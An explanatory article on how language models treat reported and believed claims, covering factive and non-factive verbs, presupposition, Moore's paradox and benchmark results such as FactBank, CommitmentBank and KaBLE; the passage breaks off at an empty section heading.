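# How language models handle claims that are reported or believed rather than asserted

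## What does a sentence such as "Alice claims that p" say about whether p is true?

People often pass on claims without vouching for them. A journalist reports what a minister said, a doctor notes what a patient believes about his illness, or a friend mentions that, according to Alice, the shop is shut. A listener can learn about both the person and the world from such a sentence, but a claim can be false even when it is reported accurately. Linguists and philosophers have studied these sentences since at least the 1950s. They now also matter in practice because people use language models (the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece) to answer questions, summarise documents and reply to users who mention what they believe. A model that confuses "someone claims or believes this" with "this is true" can present a rumour as fact, or correct a user who had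 asked about something else.

An attitude verb, such as *believe*, *know*, *claim*, *say* or *doubt*, relates someone to a claim. The claim inside the report is the embedded claim, or p. In "Alice believes that the cup is blue", p is that the cup is blue. The words "Alice believes that" are the attribution, which shows whose claim p is and how she holds it. Speaker commitment is how far the person who utters the whole sentence, who need not be Alice, vouches for p.

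Take a false claim, that Sydney is the capital of Australia (the capital is Canberra), and put it under different attributions.

| Sentence | What follows about Alice | What follows about p |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice knows that p" | She believes p | p is true; since p is in fact false, the sentence cannot be true |
| "Alice believes that p" | She believes p | Nothing |
| "Alice claims that p" | She has put p forward, sincerely or not | Nothing |
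| "Alice doubts that p" | She leans towards thinking p false | Nothing |
| "Reportedly, p" | Nothing; the source stays unnamed | Nothing, though the speaker passes p on |
| "I believe that p", spoken by Alice | She believes p, if she is sincere | Nothing, though Alice offers p with a hedge |

If p is a false claim about Australia, a speaker who says "Alice knows that p" is wrong about Australia, whatever Alice thinks, while saying "believes" or "claims" instead avoids that mistake.

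"Alice believes that p" can be true or false whether or not p is true. For example, if Alice thinks, wrongly, that Sydney is the capital of Australia and, rightly, that it lies on the coast, then it is true that she believes each claim, although only the second claim is true.

| | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The attribution is true** | "Alice believes that Sydney lies on the coast" | "Alice believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia" |
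| **The attribution is false** | "Alice believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia" | "Alice believes that Melbourne is the capital of Australia" |

The sentences about Sydney as the capital and about Canberra are the useful ones for testing a reader, human or machine. Someone who ignored Alice and checked p on a map would still give the right answer to "does Alice believe this?" for the coast and for Melbourne. Answering "is p true?" when the question was "does this person believe p?" is task confusion, which can be detected only when the two questions have different answers.

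### Verbs that take the claim for granted

The usual account of the difference between "know" and "believe" goes back to Kiparsky and Kiparsky. *Fact* (1970) sorts English predicates into factive ones, such as *regret*, *resent*, *ignore* and *be aware*, and non-factive ones, such as *suppose*, *assert*, *allege*, *claim* and *believe*. A speaker who says "I regret that it is raining" presupposes that it is raining, which means she takes the rain for granted and asserts that she regrets it. A speaker who says "I suppose that it is raining" does not presuppose that it is. Asserting p is not enough to make a predicate factive, so "true" is non-factive, because a speaker who says "It is true that John is ill" asserts that John is ill without presupposing it.

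Negation and questions show the difference between "know" and "believe". A speaker who says "Alice knows that Canberra is the capital", "Alice doesn't know that Canberra is the capital" or "Does Alice know that Canberra is the capital?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that Canberra is the capital. If "believe" replaces "know", none of the three sentences commits the speaker to that. This is why "Alice doesn't know that Sydney is the capital" is a bad way to correct Alice, because it still presents the false claim as a fact she has missed. Kiparsky and Kiparsky observe that a speaker has to reject a presupposition openly to get rid of it, as in "Abe didn't regret that he had forgotten; he had remembered". The presupposition also survives when the factive verb is embedded deeper in the sentence. A speaker who says "John appears to regret evicting his grandmother" leaves open whether John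 regrets the eviction but takes for granted that it happened.

"Alice knows that p" both entails and presupposes p, so the two relations are easy to confuse. Simons, in *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition* (2007), separates them using a class of verbs that the linguist Lauri Karttunen described in 1971 and called implicatives. "Jane managed to leave on time" entails that she left on time, while "Jane didn't manage to leave on time" entails that she did not. In contrast, "Alice doesn't know that p" still presupposes that p is true.

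Karttunen also noticed that the presuppositions of some factive verbs are easier to suspend than those of others. For example, a speaker who has no idea where Louise is can say "If Henry discovers that Louise is in New York, he'll be furious". Linguists now call expressions whose presupposition the context can easily suspend "soft triggers", and Abrusán, in *Focus, Evidentiality and Soft triggers*, counts "know" and "discover" among them. Linguists also dispute which verbs are factive. *Are there factive predicates?* (Degen and Tonhauser, 2021) reports six experiments on whether the verbs that linguists call factive share the properties that are supposed to define them. No one can accept a plain affirmative sentence with "know" and reject p. But in conditionals, and with less central verbs, people may not agree enough about whether p follows to justify a test that marks only one answer as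 correct.

### Describing Alice, or passing on her claim

An attribution can give information about Alice, but it often has another use. Urmson (1952), in *Parenthetical verbs*, observed that speakers use verbs such as "believe" to guide the hearer in how to take a statement, including how far to rely on it. He called this use parenthetical. Someone who looks out of the window and says "I believe it's raining" is seldom reporting on her own mind. She is making a hedged claim that it is raining, and could as well have said "It's raining, I believe".

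"Alice believes it's raining" can be used mainly to tell someone about the weather or mainly to tell them about Alice. Simons calls the proposition that makes an utterance relevant its main point, and shows how this can depend on the question being answered. If somebody asks "Who was Louise with last night?", the main point of the reply "Henry thinks that she was with Bill" is that Louise was with Bill, and Henry is the source. If somebody asks "What is bothering Henry?", the main point of nearly the same words is that Henry thinks this.

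Simons argues that "believe" nonetheless has a single meaning. Following a strategy of the philosopher Saul Kripke, she imagines a language in which "believe" has, by stipulation, only its ordinary sense. A speaker of that language is asked who Louise was with. She doesn't know, but she knows what Henry thinks, so she answers with Henry's belief. Her hearer notices that a fact about Henry doesn't answer the question. Assuming that she means to be helpful, he concludes that she is proposing the content of Henry's belief as the answer and that she lacks the evidence to assert it outright. The parenthetical use would therefore arise even in this language, so we don't need a second verb "believe" to explain it in English. If Simons is right, a reader needs the rest of the conversation to tell whether "Alice believes it's raining" is about Alice or about the weather.

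Even when p is the main point, the speaker has asserted only the attribution. Suppose B explains Louise's absence from meetings by saying "Henry thinks that she's left town". A listener who replies "But she hasn't" rejects the explanation without contradicting B. Replying "No he doesn't" would contradict B. Because only the attribution is asserted, a speaker can also say "Henry believes that Louise left town, but he's wrong". The equivalent in the first-person present tense, "I believe it's raining, but it isn't", is absurd, a puzzle that philosophers call Moore's paradox after G. E. Moore. A correction about the weather is therefore a normal reply to "I believe it's raining", but it doesn't answer whether the speaker believes it. Models often get that question wrong when a user has stated a false belief in the first person.

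Not every verb works well in parenthetical use. "Henry hopes that she was with Bill" is a doubtful answer to the question about Louise, and "Henry dreamt that she was with Bill" is a worse one, presumably because hopes and dreams are poor evidence. Simons adds that the dream is acceptable if Henry has a reputation as a seer. In two large experiments on how acceptable people find such sentences, *Evidential meaning of English clause-embedding verbs* found that non-factive verbs suit this use best. Factive verbs can also be used this way. "Henry discovered that she had a job interview at Princeton" is a good answer to "Where did Louise go last week?", even though the speakers don't already share p. The speaker is still committed to p, since Henry can discover only what is true. This is why "Henry, entirely incorrectly, realized that she failed calculus" makes no sense, while a speaker can say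 that Henry is wrongly *convinced* she failed calculus to convey that she did not.

A verb used parenthetically acts as an evidential marker, a word or phrase that gives the source of a claim, such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "I was told". According to Rooryck's 2001 survey, evidentials combine information about the source with an evaluation of the claim. In some languages, including Bulgarian and Turkish, speakers can do this with the form of the verb. Such markers mostly develop from verbs of perception and saying. English "hear" seems to be partway through this change, since people say "I hear that Mary won the prize" in the present tense about something they heard last week. Markers and verbs can also be combined in one sentence. In "I hear that Bill says that Peter suspects she's looking for another job", an example Simons credits to Kai von Fintel, the innermost clause gives the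 proposed answer and the words before it describe the evidence, so omitting them would present a third-hand suspicion as fact.

### Why "thinks" can suggest that the claim is false

The literal meaning of "Alice believes that p" leaves open whether p is true, but listeners often infer more. Among people who all know that Nikola Tesla designed the Tesla coil, "Kim believes that Tesla designed the Tesla coil" sounds odd, as if Tesla hadn't designed it. Alxatib and Ðurović, in *Neg-raising believe and Maximize Presupposition*, describe the current explanation, which is that "believe" competes with "know". Both verbs ascribe the same belief to Kim, but "know" also presupposes that p is true. Under a principle called Maximize Presupposition, a speaker choosing between two sentences that otherwise convey the same thing should use the one that presupposes more, provided the context supports the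 presupposition. When a speaker uses "believes" where this principle favors "knows", the listener wonders why.

The first inference is weak: p is not common belief between the two of them. That could be so for dull reasons, for instance because she expects the listener not to have heard about it. In 2008 the linguist Emmanuel Chemla proposed a route to something stronger, which Rouillard and Schwarz, in *Presuppositional implicatures* (2018), set out and criticise. Write $B_s[p]$ for "the speaker believes p" and $B_a[p]$ for "the addressee believes p". The speaker is an *authority* on p if the addressee takes it that whatever she believes on the matter is so, that is, if $B_a[B_s[p] \Rightarrow p]$. To use "know" properly she must believe p and be an authority on it. When she avoids "know", the addressee concludes that she does not believe p or does not think herself an authority:

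$$\neg B_s[p] \;\lor\; \neg B_s B_a[B_s[p] \Rightarrow p]$$

If the addressee also assumes that the speaker considers herself an authority, the right-hand option is ruled out, which leaves $\neg B_s[p]$, meaning that she does not believe p. To conclude that she believes p is false, the addressee must also assume that she has made up her mind about whether p is true.

All of this holds for "John believes that I have a sister". People know whether they have sisters, so the listener can fairly retort "Hey, wait a minute! You don't have a sister?" Rouillard and Schwarz find the corresponding retort odd after "John believes that Mary has a sister". They conclude that the strength of the hint depends on whether the speaker is a reliable source about p. They also think that Chemla's account predicts too strong an inference from "I believe that Mary is pregnant". The speaker plainly believes p, which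 rules out the left-hand option, so the account predicts that she expects the listener not to take her word for it. On their view, people infer only that she does not consider herself a reliable source on the pregnancy, which is close to the hedge Urmson had in mind.

These are linguists' judgements about single sentences. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured a related effect of the verb in people and in 41 language models. In their passages, one character puts an object in, say, a box, and another moves it to a basket while the first is either present or away. The text then breaks off after words such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The researchers used completions from 613 participants in an earlier experiment, and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to "box" and "basket".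 Both people and models favoured the box, the out-of-date location, more after "thinks" than after "looks". The size of the effect in people was well within the range found across the models, so the statistics of ordinary text could in principle be enough to produce it. It is unclear whether the competition with "knows" causes the effect, because a sentence about where John looks differs in several ways from one about what he thinks.

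### Why "I don't think that p" means more than it seems to

Almost everyone hears "I don't think that Sydney is the capital of Australia" as "I think that Sydney is *not* the capital", although the first sentence is literally also true of someone who has never thought about it. A speaker who uses the sentence parenthetically is therefore offering a hedged denial that Sydney is the capital. Linguists call this way of interpreting the negation neg-raising. It happens with "think" and "believe" but not with "claim" or "know". For example, "Alice didn't claim that the shop is shut" doesn't imply that she claimed it is open.

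A listener can infer from "Alice does not believe p" that Alice believes not-p by assuming that she has an opinion, so that she believes either p or not-p. Accounts differ on where this assumption comes from. On one account it is a presupposition of "believe", and on another the listener infers it from the alternatives that the speaker did not use. A rival account explains the inference without the assumption, by having the grammar place "not" inside the embedded clause. Alxatib and Ðurović doubt that grammar is the full explanation, because "Kim is not of the opinion that Mars can be colonized" is also understood to mean that Kim thinks Mars cannot be colonized, although "of the opinion" fails the usual grammatical tests for a moved negation.

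Alxatib and Ðurović focus on how negation affects the hint that p is false. "Kim does not believe that Tesla designed the Tesla coil" is quite natural among people who know that he did. They explain this by comparing the situations in which each sentence is true. "Kim knows that p" is true only in those situations where Kim believes that p and p is true. It is therefore stronger than "Kim believes that p", and a speaker who chooses the weaker sentence hints that p is false. "Kim does not know that p" requires that p be true and that Kim not believe it, perhaps because Kim has no opinion. "Kim does not believe that p", as people understand it, requires that Kim believe the opposite, whether p is true or false. Neither negated sentence is stronger than the other, so a speaker who chooses "does not believe" over "does not know" casts no doubt on p by that choice.

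### How researchers study models on these questions

Much of the evidence about language models comes from their answers. Researchers give a model a sentence and a question, or, as Trott and colleagues did, compare the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. A model can answer correctly for the wrong reasons, so other researchers study its internal computations. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer of its network as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether p is true, from those activations. An intervention is a change to a model's activations, or to its attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words), to see whether its answer changes. A probe can succeed on information the model never uses when it answers, so researchers need interventions to find out whether the model uses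 that information.

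## Can models tell from the verb whether the embedded claim is presented as true?

Researchers were testing computer programs on the difference between factive and non-factive verbs before chatbots became common, using either inference tests or human ratings.

In an inference test, the program is given a premise (the whole sentence) and a hypothesis (the embedded claim). It should answer "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. For the hypothesis "The shop is shut", the correct answer is "entailment" if the premise is "Alice realised that the shop is shut" and "neutral" if it is "Alice claimed that the shop is shut". In a rating test, people first rate how far the speaker vouches for the embedded claim, and the program has to match their ratings.

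### From a sentence to a score

CommitmentBank (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) collects such ratings for naturally occurring passages. In each passage, the attitude verb is under a negation, a modal such as "might", a question or an "if". These normally cancel a conclusion ("Alice might be at home" doesn't imply that she is) but usually not the presupposition of a factive verb, so a program has to take both the verb and its surroundings into account.

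*SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language-understanding tests, includes an example in its instructions for human raters. A speaker hears a serious child called Artemis laugh and says, "I didn't know she had a sense of humor." Raters judge how certain the speaker is that Artemis had a sense of humour, from 1 (completely certain that it is true) to 7 (completely certain that it is false). The answer is 1, because the speaker denies only that she knew, and "know" presupposes the embedded claim even under "didn't". A reader who applied "didn't" to the sense of humour would answer 7, and one who thought the negation left the matter open would answer 4. The rating describes the speaker's certainty, so it would still be 1 if she were mistaken about Artemis.

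FactBank, a collection that Saurí and Pustejovsky released in 2009, records the views of everyone in a sentence. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) illustrate this with "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", which receives three annotations.

| Whose view | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Trurit's saying it | True |
| The author | The phasing out | Unknown |
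| Trurit Inc. | The phasing out | True |

Suppose that a model labels the saying correctly, labels the phasing out as true for the author, and leaves out Trurit's view. It has one correct annotation and one wrong one, and it has missed two of the three in the key. Researchers usually score this kind of task with F1, which penalises both wrong and missing annotations:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{missed}} = \frac{2}{2 + 1 + 2} = 0.4$$

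The model scores 0.5 on the author's views alone and 0 on Trurit's alone. A model that accepts a company's claims as fact can therefore still get a middling overall score.

MegaVeridicality (2018) uses sentences like "Someone believed that something happened", which give raters almost nothing to go on except the verb. According to *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021), people rating such sentences tend to judge the embedded claim true whether or not the verb guarantees it. A model that infers p from "Someone believed that p" would then agree with most raters but be wrong by the linguists' definition. Degen and Tonhauser's experiments, which cast doubt on a sharp line between factive and other verbs, give another reason to check where an answer key came from before interpreting a model's score.

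### What the early tests found

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews this early work. In 2019 Ross and Pavlick tested inference models on 1,500 sentence pairs with 137 verbs. Both people and BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, tended to treat the embedded claim as following from the report. Jiang and de Marneffe evaluated models on CommitmentBank the same year, and the title of their later study (2021) ends with its result, "BERT for event factuality fails on pragmatics". In 2024 Basmov and colleagues found that large language models' entailment judgements also became unreliable when the researchers put a sentence under a non-factive verb or an evidential adverb.

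High scores from that period also need careful interpretation. *Exploring Transitivity* chained two inferences, one from a report to its embedded claim and another from that claim to something that follows from it. After training on artificial sentences of this kind, BERT and even an LSTM, an older type of network, answered more than 99% of new ones correctly. But the training and test sentences came from a random split of the same artificial set, so a network could do well by learning which verbs went with which label.

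### Who believes what in a FactBank sentence

Murzaku and Rambow ran seven large models on FactBank in early 2025, without training them on the task. In the better of their two set-ups, a separate trained model first marked the events. The language model then had to identify the sources and label each event from each source's standpoint.

| Model | F1 for the author's views (%) | F1 for other people's views (%) |
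|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 75.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65.3 | 18.2 |

Without training specifically for FactBank, o1 beat the best earlier system, which had such training and scored 76.6% on the author's views. The scores for other people's views are far lower, but they depend on more than whether the models understood verbs such as "said", because an annotation counts only if the source, the event and the label all match the key. FactBank also has its own convention for naming sources, under which the source in the Trurit example would be just "Inc."; Murzaku and Rambow used GPT-4o to convert the models' answers to this format.

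They also sorted R1's errors on other people's views. R1 gave the wrong source in 123 cases, missed an event in 77, annotated an event that was not in the key in 73, and chose the wrong label in 53. Wrong labels were about one error in six. Typically, R1 labeled an event such as the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple" as true or probable, although nobody had committed to its happening. The wrong sources matter more for attribution, because R1 often gave the author as the source when the correct answer was the person the author was quoting. R1 also had trouble working out what pronouns such as "it" referred to.

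The high author scores combine results for claims that the author makes outright and claims that the author only reports, so they don't measure how often a model can recognise that an author has reported a claim without taking a position on whether it is true. All seven models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Languages that mark hearsay in the grammar

Turkish speakers can mark a claim as hearsay with a verb ending, while English speakers need a separate verb or an extra word. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means that Ahmet saw Ali, and the verb's ending (-DI in linguists' notation) traditionally suggests that the speaker witnessed it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş*, with the ending -mIş, means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested whether the choice of ending also depends on how much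 the speaker trusts the source.

Seventy-five native speakers completed sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Among the answers that used -DI or -mIş, people chose -DI 67.7% of the time after a trustworthy source and 51.8% after an untrustworthy one. This difference would not be expected if -mIş marked only hearsay, because the speaker has the news from somebody else in both cases. A listener can therefore learn something from the ending about the speaker's commitment to the claim as well as about where it came from.

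Ten language models then completed 200 such sentences. In the most open version of the task, Gemma-3-27B shifted in the same direction as people, and its use of -DI fell from 98.5% to 88.9% of usable answers. A Turkish version of Gemma 2 showed a smaller shift, while Orbita shifted in the opposite direction, with -DI rising from 67.5% to 81.5%. Qwen3-32B showed no reliable effect, and two models never used -mIş at all. Many answers contained neither ending. Asking explicitly for the past tense raised Gemma-3-27B's usable answers from 64.5% to 96% and increased its shift to 13.4 points, close to the human shift.

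Part of the failure thus came from following instructions badly, and most of the models were small. The models also used -DI so often that it hid whatever else they had learned. Gemma used it far more often than people did, even for gossip from the neighbour. Karakaş and Şimşek tested which ending a model writes, so their results don't show whether a model treats a claim as less certain when it reads -mIş.

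### Where John will look, and where he "thinks" the book is

Trott and colleagues' other results help make sense of the shift they found after "thinks" towards an object's old location. For 192 passages based on 12 stories, they computed $\log P(\text{box}) - \log P(\text{basket})$, which should be positive if John was away when the book was moved from the box to the basket, and negative if he was present.

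Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their preference depending on what John had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. A tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, was associated with about 8 more percentage points of accuracy, but the best model had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as some others. The amount of training text and further training to follow instructions made no reliable difference. In a further test of seven larger models, all seven responded to what John had seen, but none scored above 73.4%.

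The effect of "thinks" also grew with model size and appeared in all seven of the larger models. Trott and colleagues estimated this effect across all the passages, including those in which John watches the book being moved and so has good reason to think it is in the basket. "Thinks" therefore makes both models and people more likely to attribute a false belief to John, even when the story gives him a true one.

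The models resemble people in this respect, but they are clearly worse at tracking what John saw. Trott and colleagues suggest that the first ability is easier to learn from text, because working out what John knows requires a model to keep track of who was in the room. If writers often use "X thinks that p" when p is doubtful or false, a model can learn to associate "thinks" with false beliefs. The effect of "thinks" would then come from word patterns, at least in models, though Trott and colleagues also point out that the association is useful only to a model that can estimate whether p is true. None of the passages contains "knows", so the experiment can't show whether a model treats factive and non-factive verbs differently.

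### When the wording changes but the inference shouldn't

A model that has learned what words mean and one that has learned only which words occur together will give the same answers to most ordinary questions. Researchers can tell them apart by paraphrasing the questions, or by changing a few words so that the meaning changes.

*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle presuppositions in conditionals. Nearly everyone concludes from "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" that Theo has a wife. Standard theories predict only the weaker conclusion that he has a wife *if he hates sonnets*. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem. The researchers started with 900 sentences and varied them to make about 8,500. They tested four small models: RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT trained for inference, and the one-billion-parameter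 versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. On the original sentences, RoBERTa and DeBERTa agreed with the human answers 100% of the time before any further training. The same answers score 0% against the theories, which predict "neutral" for every sentence.

Some of the variations put the presupposition under an attitude verb, as in "Sarah believes her friend is upstairs", where the human answer is that Sarah has a friend. The inference seems safe because people are rarely wrong about having friends, but "Tom believes his guardian angel is upstairs" doesn't commit the speaker to guardian angels. Azin and colleagues grouped the belief sentences with two other variations, which added an "and" to the condition or rephrased the sentence with "either ... or". RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored above 90% on the group, and 99% to 100% after further training on similar examples. But the human answer in this group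 was "entailment", so a model that always answered "entailment" would have done as well. And the presupposition comes from "her" inside the embedded claim, regardless of how the model interprets "believes".

Another group of variations changes the correct answer. "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" suggests that Matt has a wetsuit, but "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" doesn't. Before the further training, the models recognised only 24% to 52% of the changed sentences as neutral. Afterwards, all four scored below 4% on sentences with "again", such as one in which a woman will never watch *Titanic* again and the models must judge whether she has seen *Star Wars*. But Llama scored above 80% on one type of possessive sentence.

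The researchers also measured how strongly each input word influenced the answer. In RoBERTa, the words that carry the presupposition had 11 to 17 times the influence of an average word. In DeBERTa, they had less influence than average, although both models scored about 99% on the belief, "and" and "either ... or" sentences. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model used the relevant words. The further training also taught the models a false rule about "again". Three of them scored below 15% on sentences where only an irrelevant detail had changed, although most had scored above 80% on these sentences before that training.

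These are strong signs that the models rely on word patterns, but they were far smaller than the models behind current chatbots. A follow-up by Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small models. The models and 120 people rated how likely the presupposition was in 90 sentences, which varied in how much the "if" clause bears on the presupposition. For example, being a scuba diver makes it likelier that John has a wetsuit, but flying to London has no bearing on whether he has a sister. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4, checked the models' written reasoning against a list of more than 50 questions, such as whether it identified the presupposition correctly. The models whose ratings came closest to the human ones often reasoned poorly, and did worse on this check than models with less human-like ratings.

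Azin, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of surface pattern matching. But people can also make good judgements about sentences they explain badly, so poor explanations are weaker evidence of this than the wetsuit errors. The judge model was also imperfect. On a sample of its decisions, it agreed with two linguistics students 79% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 89% of the time.

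### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The sentences so far either report somebody else's view or use a verb to show how far the speaker vouches for p. A speaker who simply asserts p vouches for it without such a verb. Moore's paradox, here in the form "p, but I don't believe that p", tests whether models understand this. Both halves can be true together, since it often rains when a person doesn't believe it is raining. The sentence is absurd because the speaker presents herself as believing p by asserting it, then denies that she believes it.

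Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 200 everyday claims such as "The side gate is closed". The models judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she sincerely said "p, but that's okay", "p, but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence) or "p, but it isn't", where p is the claim. Overall, they accepted the first most often, Moore's sentence less often and the outright contradiction least often, which is also how people rank them. Haiku with reasoning did not follow this order.

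When the researchers paraphrased the second half of the sentence or inserted other material between the halves, no family accepted the new versions more often than the original, so the models weren't merely recognising a famous string of words. The researchers also kept the words and changed the situation. Robin's teacher asks her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, and she says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she isn't asserting that the gate is closed. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without it. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin says in the same classroom but doesn't read from the sheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. Most of the models therefore responded to whether Robin was asserting the claim, not just to the classroom setting.

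Zheng and colleagues then used the Rational Speech Act framework to try to find out how the models reached these judgements. The framework is a mathematical account of conversation in which a listener works out a speaker's situation by considering what the speaker would say in each possible one. Suppose there are four possible situations.

| Robin's situation | Is the sentence literally true? | Does it make sense to say it? |
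|---|---|---|
| p is true; she has checked and believes it | No | No |
| p is true; she has no evidence and no opinion | Yes | No |
| p is true and her evidence shows it, but she can't bring herself to believe it | Yes | Yes |
| p is false and she knows it; she reads p aloud from her notes | No | Yes |

The third row describes, for example, an engineer's friend on a glass skywalk. She has seen the inspection results and watched people cross, yet she still expects the glass to give way. Literal truth gives the wrong result in the second and fourth rows, so a speaker must also follow norms about what she may say. Zheng and colleagues write $A(s,u)=1$ if the norms let Robin say sentence $u$ in situation $s$, and $0$ if they don't. Among the sentences open to her, she prefers those that are true in fewer situations, because they tell the listener more. If $N(u)$ is the number of situations in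 which $u$ is literally true, then

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \frac{A(s,u)}{N(u)}, \qquad L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u \mid s)$$

Here $S_1$ is the probability that Robin says $u$ in situation $s$, $P(s)$ is how likely $s$ was beforehand, and $L_1$ is the listener's conclusion. When Robin reads from her notes, for instance, she may say plain p, which is true in three of the situations, or Moore's sentence, which is true in two. The weights 1/3 and 1/2 give these sentences probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, a listener who hears it should rule that situation out, however likely the situation was beforehand.

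The researchers expanded the list to 12 situations. The models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation (as speakers) and, in separate prompts, how likely each situation was given what she said (as listeners). As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models mostly followed the norm of asserting only what one believes. On the skywalk, they rated Robin likely to say that it isn't safe, against her own evidence, and most of them ruled out Moore's sentence. But as listeners, they judged that a person on the skywalk might well say Moore's sentence. With reasoning switched on, the models in each family accepted as listeners between 27% and 58% of the situations that they had ruled out as speakers. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%.

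The models' written reasoning suggests that they reach the answer another way. Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,741 reasoning texts. When Robin's sentence came without any context, the models rejected it in 70% of the texts on the basis of Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence sensible, they usually accepted it by reinterpreting it, for instance as a report of what the notes said. Haiku cited the rule in every text about the skywalk and rejected the sentence because of it in about half of them. No model in any of the texts reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could properly assert.

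Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The mismatch between speaker and listener ratings supports this, but they didn't collect such ratings from people, who might be inconsistent too. They also acknowledge that models' written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what the models compute. The models still apply the rule when the sentences are paraphrased and drop it when Robin is only reading aloud, so the rule is much more than a word pattern. They appear to have learned something general about when a speaker vouches for a claim, even if they don't infer it from her state of mind. The evidence about the verbs themselves is weaker, because none of the experiments on John's book, Theo's wife and Robin's gate replaces "knows" with "thinks" while keeping everything else the same.

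## Do models acknowledge a user's stated belief when the belief is false?

The KaBLE test questions put the same claim after "I know", "I believe" and "James believes" while keeping the rest of the question the same. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced KaBLE in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) with results for 15 language models, and published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. In the belief confirmation task, a model must say whether a person holds a belief that the prompt has just attributed to them. Their best-known result is that when a user writes "I believe that p" and p is false, many models fail to confirm that the user believes it.

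### One claim in thirteen templates

Suzgun and colleagues collected 500 true statements from ten subjects, including history, literature, mathematics and medicine, and checked them against sources such as Britannica and NASA. They then made 500 false statements by changing key details in the true ones. One false statement, which appears in Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. (Urban II called it, to recover the Holy Land from Muslim rule.) The researchers put each of the 1,000 statements into 13 templates to make 13,000 questions, which the models answer with "Yes", "No" or "Undeterminable".

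The table shows the templates with the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The true version has Canberra instead of Sydney. The accepted answers come from Suzgun and colleagues' public leaderboard.

| Question | Accepted if p is true (Canberra) | Accepted if p is false (Sydney) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Sydney is the capital? | Yes | No, Undeterminable |
| Sydney is the capital. Is it true that Sydney is the capital? | Yes | No answer presumed |
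| I know that Sydney is the capital. Is it true that Sydney is the capital? | Yes | No answer presumed |
| I believe that Sydney is the capital. Is it true that Sydney is the capital? | Yes | No, Undeterminable |
| I believe that Sydney is the capital. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital? | Yes | Yes |
| I believe that Sydney is the capital. Do I really believe that Sydney is the capital? | Yes, Undeterminable | Yes, Undeterminable |
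| James believes that Sydney is the capital. Does James believe that Sydney is the capital? (also with Mary) | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that Sydney is the capital. Mary does not believe that Sydney is the capital. Does James believe that Sydney is the capital? (also with the names swapped) | Yes | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that Sydney is the capital. Is it true that Sydney is the capital? | Yes | No answer presumed |
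| James knows that Mary knows that Sydney is the capital. Does Mary know that Sydney is the capital? | Yes | No answer presumed |
| James knows that Mary knows that Sydney is the capital. Does James know that Sydney is the capital? | Yes, Undeterminable | No answer presumed |

Suzgun and colleagues presume no right answer for five templates when the claim is false, because all five begin by asserting the claim or saying that somebody knows it. A model could answer "No" because Sydney isn't Australia's capital, or "Yes" because the prompt states or implies that it is. "I believe" doesn't commit the speaker to the claim in this way, so a model gets no credit if it then answers "Yes" to "Is it true that Sydney is the capital?"

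"Yes" is an accepted answer in every belief-confirmation template, so a model that agreed with everything would get full marks. Even the templates in which Mary does not believe p ask only about James. KaBLE has no question like "James believes that Canberra is the capital. Does James believe that Sydney is the capital?", where the answer should be "No". A high score on these templates is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of beliefs, but a low score on false beliefs is much stronger evidence of a problem, because the prompt contains the answer.

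### "I believe" and "James believes"

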